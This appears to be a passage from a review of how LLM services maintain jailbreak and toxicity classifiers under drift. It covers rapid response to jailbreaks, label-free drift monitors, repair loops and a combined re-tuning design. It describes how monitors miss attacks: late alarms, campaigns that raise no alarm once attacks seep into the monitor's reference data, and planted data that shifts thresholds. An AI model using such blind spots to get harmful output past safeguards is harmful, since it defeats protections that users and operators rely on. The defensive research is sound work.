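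Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. This suggests that the classifier had become better at recognising the attacks.

Rapid response doesn't assume that next month's attacks will resemble last month's, but it assumes that the company notices a new attack soon after it starts. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can identify successful jailbreaks. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate by itself if a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the damage may occur before the company responds.

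More recent work tries to detect the change automatically. *DriftGuard* updates a toxicity classifier after an alarm, and found that training on a selection of difficult cases gave better results than training on a random balanced sample. All its tests were offline. Sandoval and Topcu built a fuller maintenance loop around the corrective layer described earlier:

1. A monitor watches the layer's estimates of how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It needs no labels.
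2. When the monitor raises an alarm, reviewers label 300 recent cases and the company refits the layer.
3. The company accepts the update only if detection and over-blocking are each no more than five points worse than before the drift.
4. If the update fails, reviewers label more cases, up to four rounds in total. After that, the company retrains the classifier itself.

The monitor detected all ten simulated attack campaigns in every run, but the median alarm came only when attacks made up 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A simpler monitor that compared the classifier's scores, much like Leong's, also detected every campaign. It raised no false alarms, but its alarms came slightly later, at 13.4%. Neither result is much help for detecting harms that make up 1 request in 100,000.

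Of the 100 repairs, 79 succeeded, but the update improved detection in only 44 of those 79, and the median gain across all 79 was 1.4 points. Many repairs therefore succeeded because performance had never fallen far enough to fail the test. The median number of labels used was 600, which a company could easily obtain.

Sandoval and Topcu then ran several campaigns in a row. After each repair, they added the latest attacks to the reference data that defined normal traffic for the monitor. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm. In the longest sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of the "normal" data. A company should therefore keep at least one reference set that its routine never updates.

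### A combined design

These procedures could fit together as follows for a service that re-tunes every four weeks:

1. Calculate a candidate threshold from a recent week of benign traffic, using the small correction from conformal risk control and limiting how many requests each account contributes.
2. Give the candidate to a red team, and release it only if it meets both the cap on false positives and a minimum detection rate.
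3. If someone finds a serious new attack, tighten the safeguard at once, then retrain the classifier on imitations of the attack. Give each emergency change a review date so that temporary restrictions don't accumulate.
4. Loosen the threshold only after people have reviewed the reason for the change.
5. Label 10,000 random requests in every window, including unflagged ones.
6. Test every change on a frozen reference set of benign and harmful prompts that outsiders can't add to. Keep new examples in a separate set so that the old results remain comparable.

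The design makes loosening harder than tightening because misses mostly stay hidden, while planted data and one-sided complaints tend to push the threshold upwards.

In the earlier example of benign drift, the ordinary routine raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.63 for the second window, and detection falls from 75% to 65%. If the company requires at least 75% detection, the combined design keeps the old threshold and calls for a better classifier. The false-positive rate in that window is then 4.2% instead of 2.1%, which adds about 210,000 false alarms a day. That could be acceptable with a good fallback. For mild harms, or if every flag means a refusal, the company should choose a lower minimum detection rate.

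The evidence for the parts varies a good deal:

| Part of the design | Support |
|---|---|
| Re-tuning on benign traffic | Tests on stored prompts brought false positives back close to their target; results on live traffic are scarce |
| Red-team test before release | Long tests have found real weaknesses, but the gated loop comes without published results |
| Fast tightening after an attack | Strong results on a 2024 benchmark with six known strategies |
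| Loosening only after a review | Reasoning alone |
| Random audit | Mathematical guarantees and offline tests, but far too few labels for rare harms |
| Frozen reference set | Five simulated sequences of attacks, plus the reasoning about planted data |

The audit is the weakest part for rare harms. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 10,000 random requests, then at 95% confidence a day's 10 million requests could still include up to about 3,000 harmful ones. The audit would therefore reveal a collapse in the classifier's performance only for fairly common harms.

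Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination. A company could already test the benign half on its old logs by replaying each round and checking the false-positive rate in the following window. The harmful half would take longer, because the red team would have to attack each new threshold in turn.
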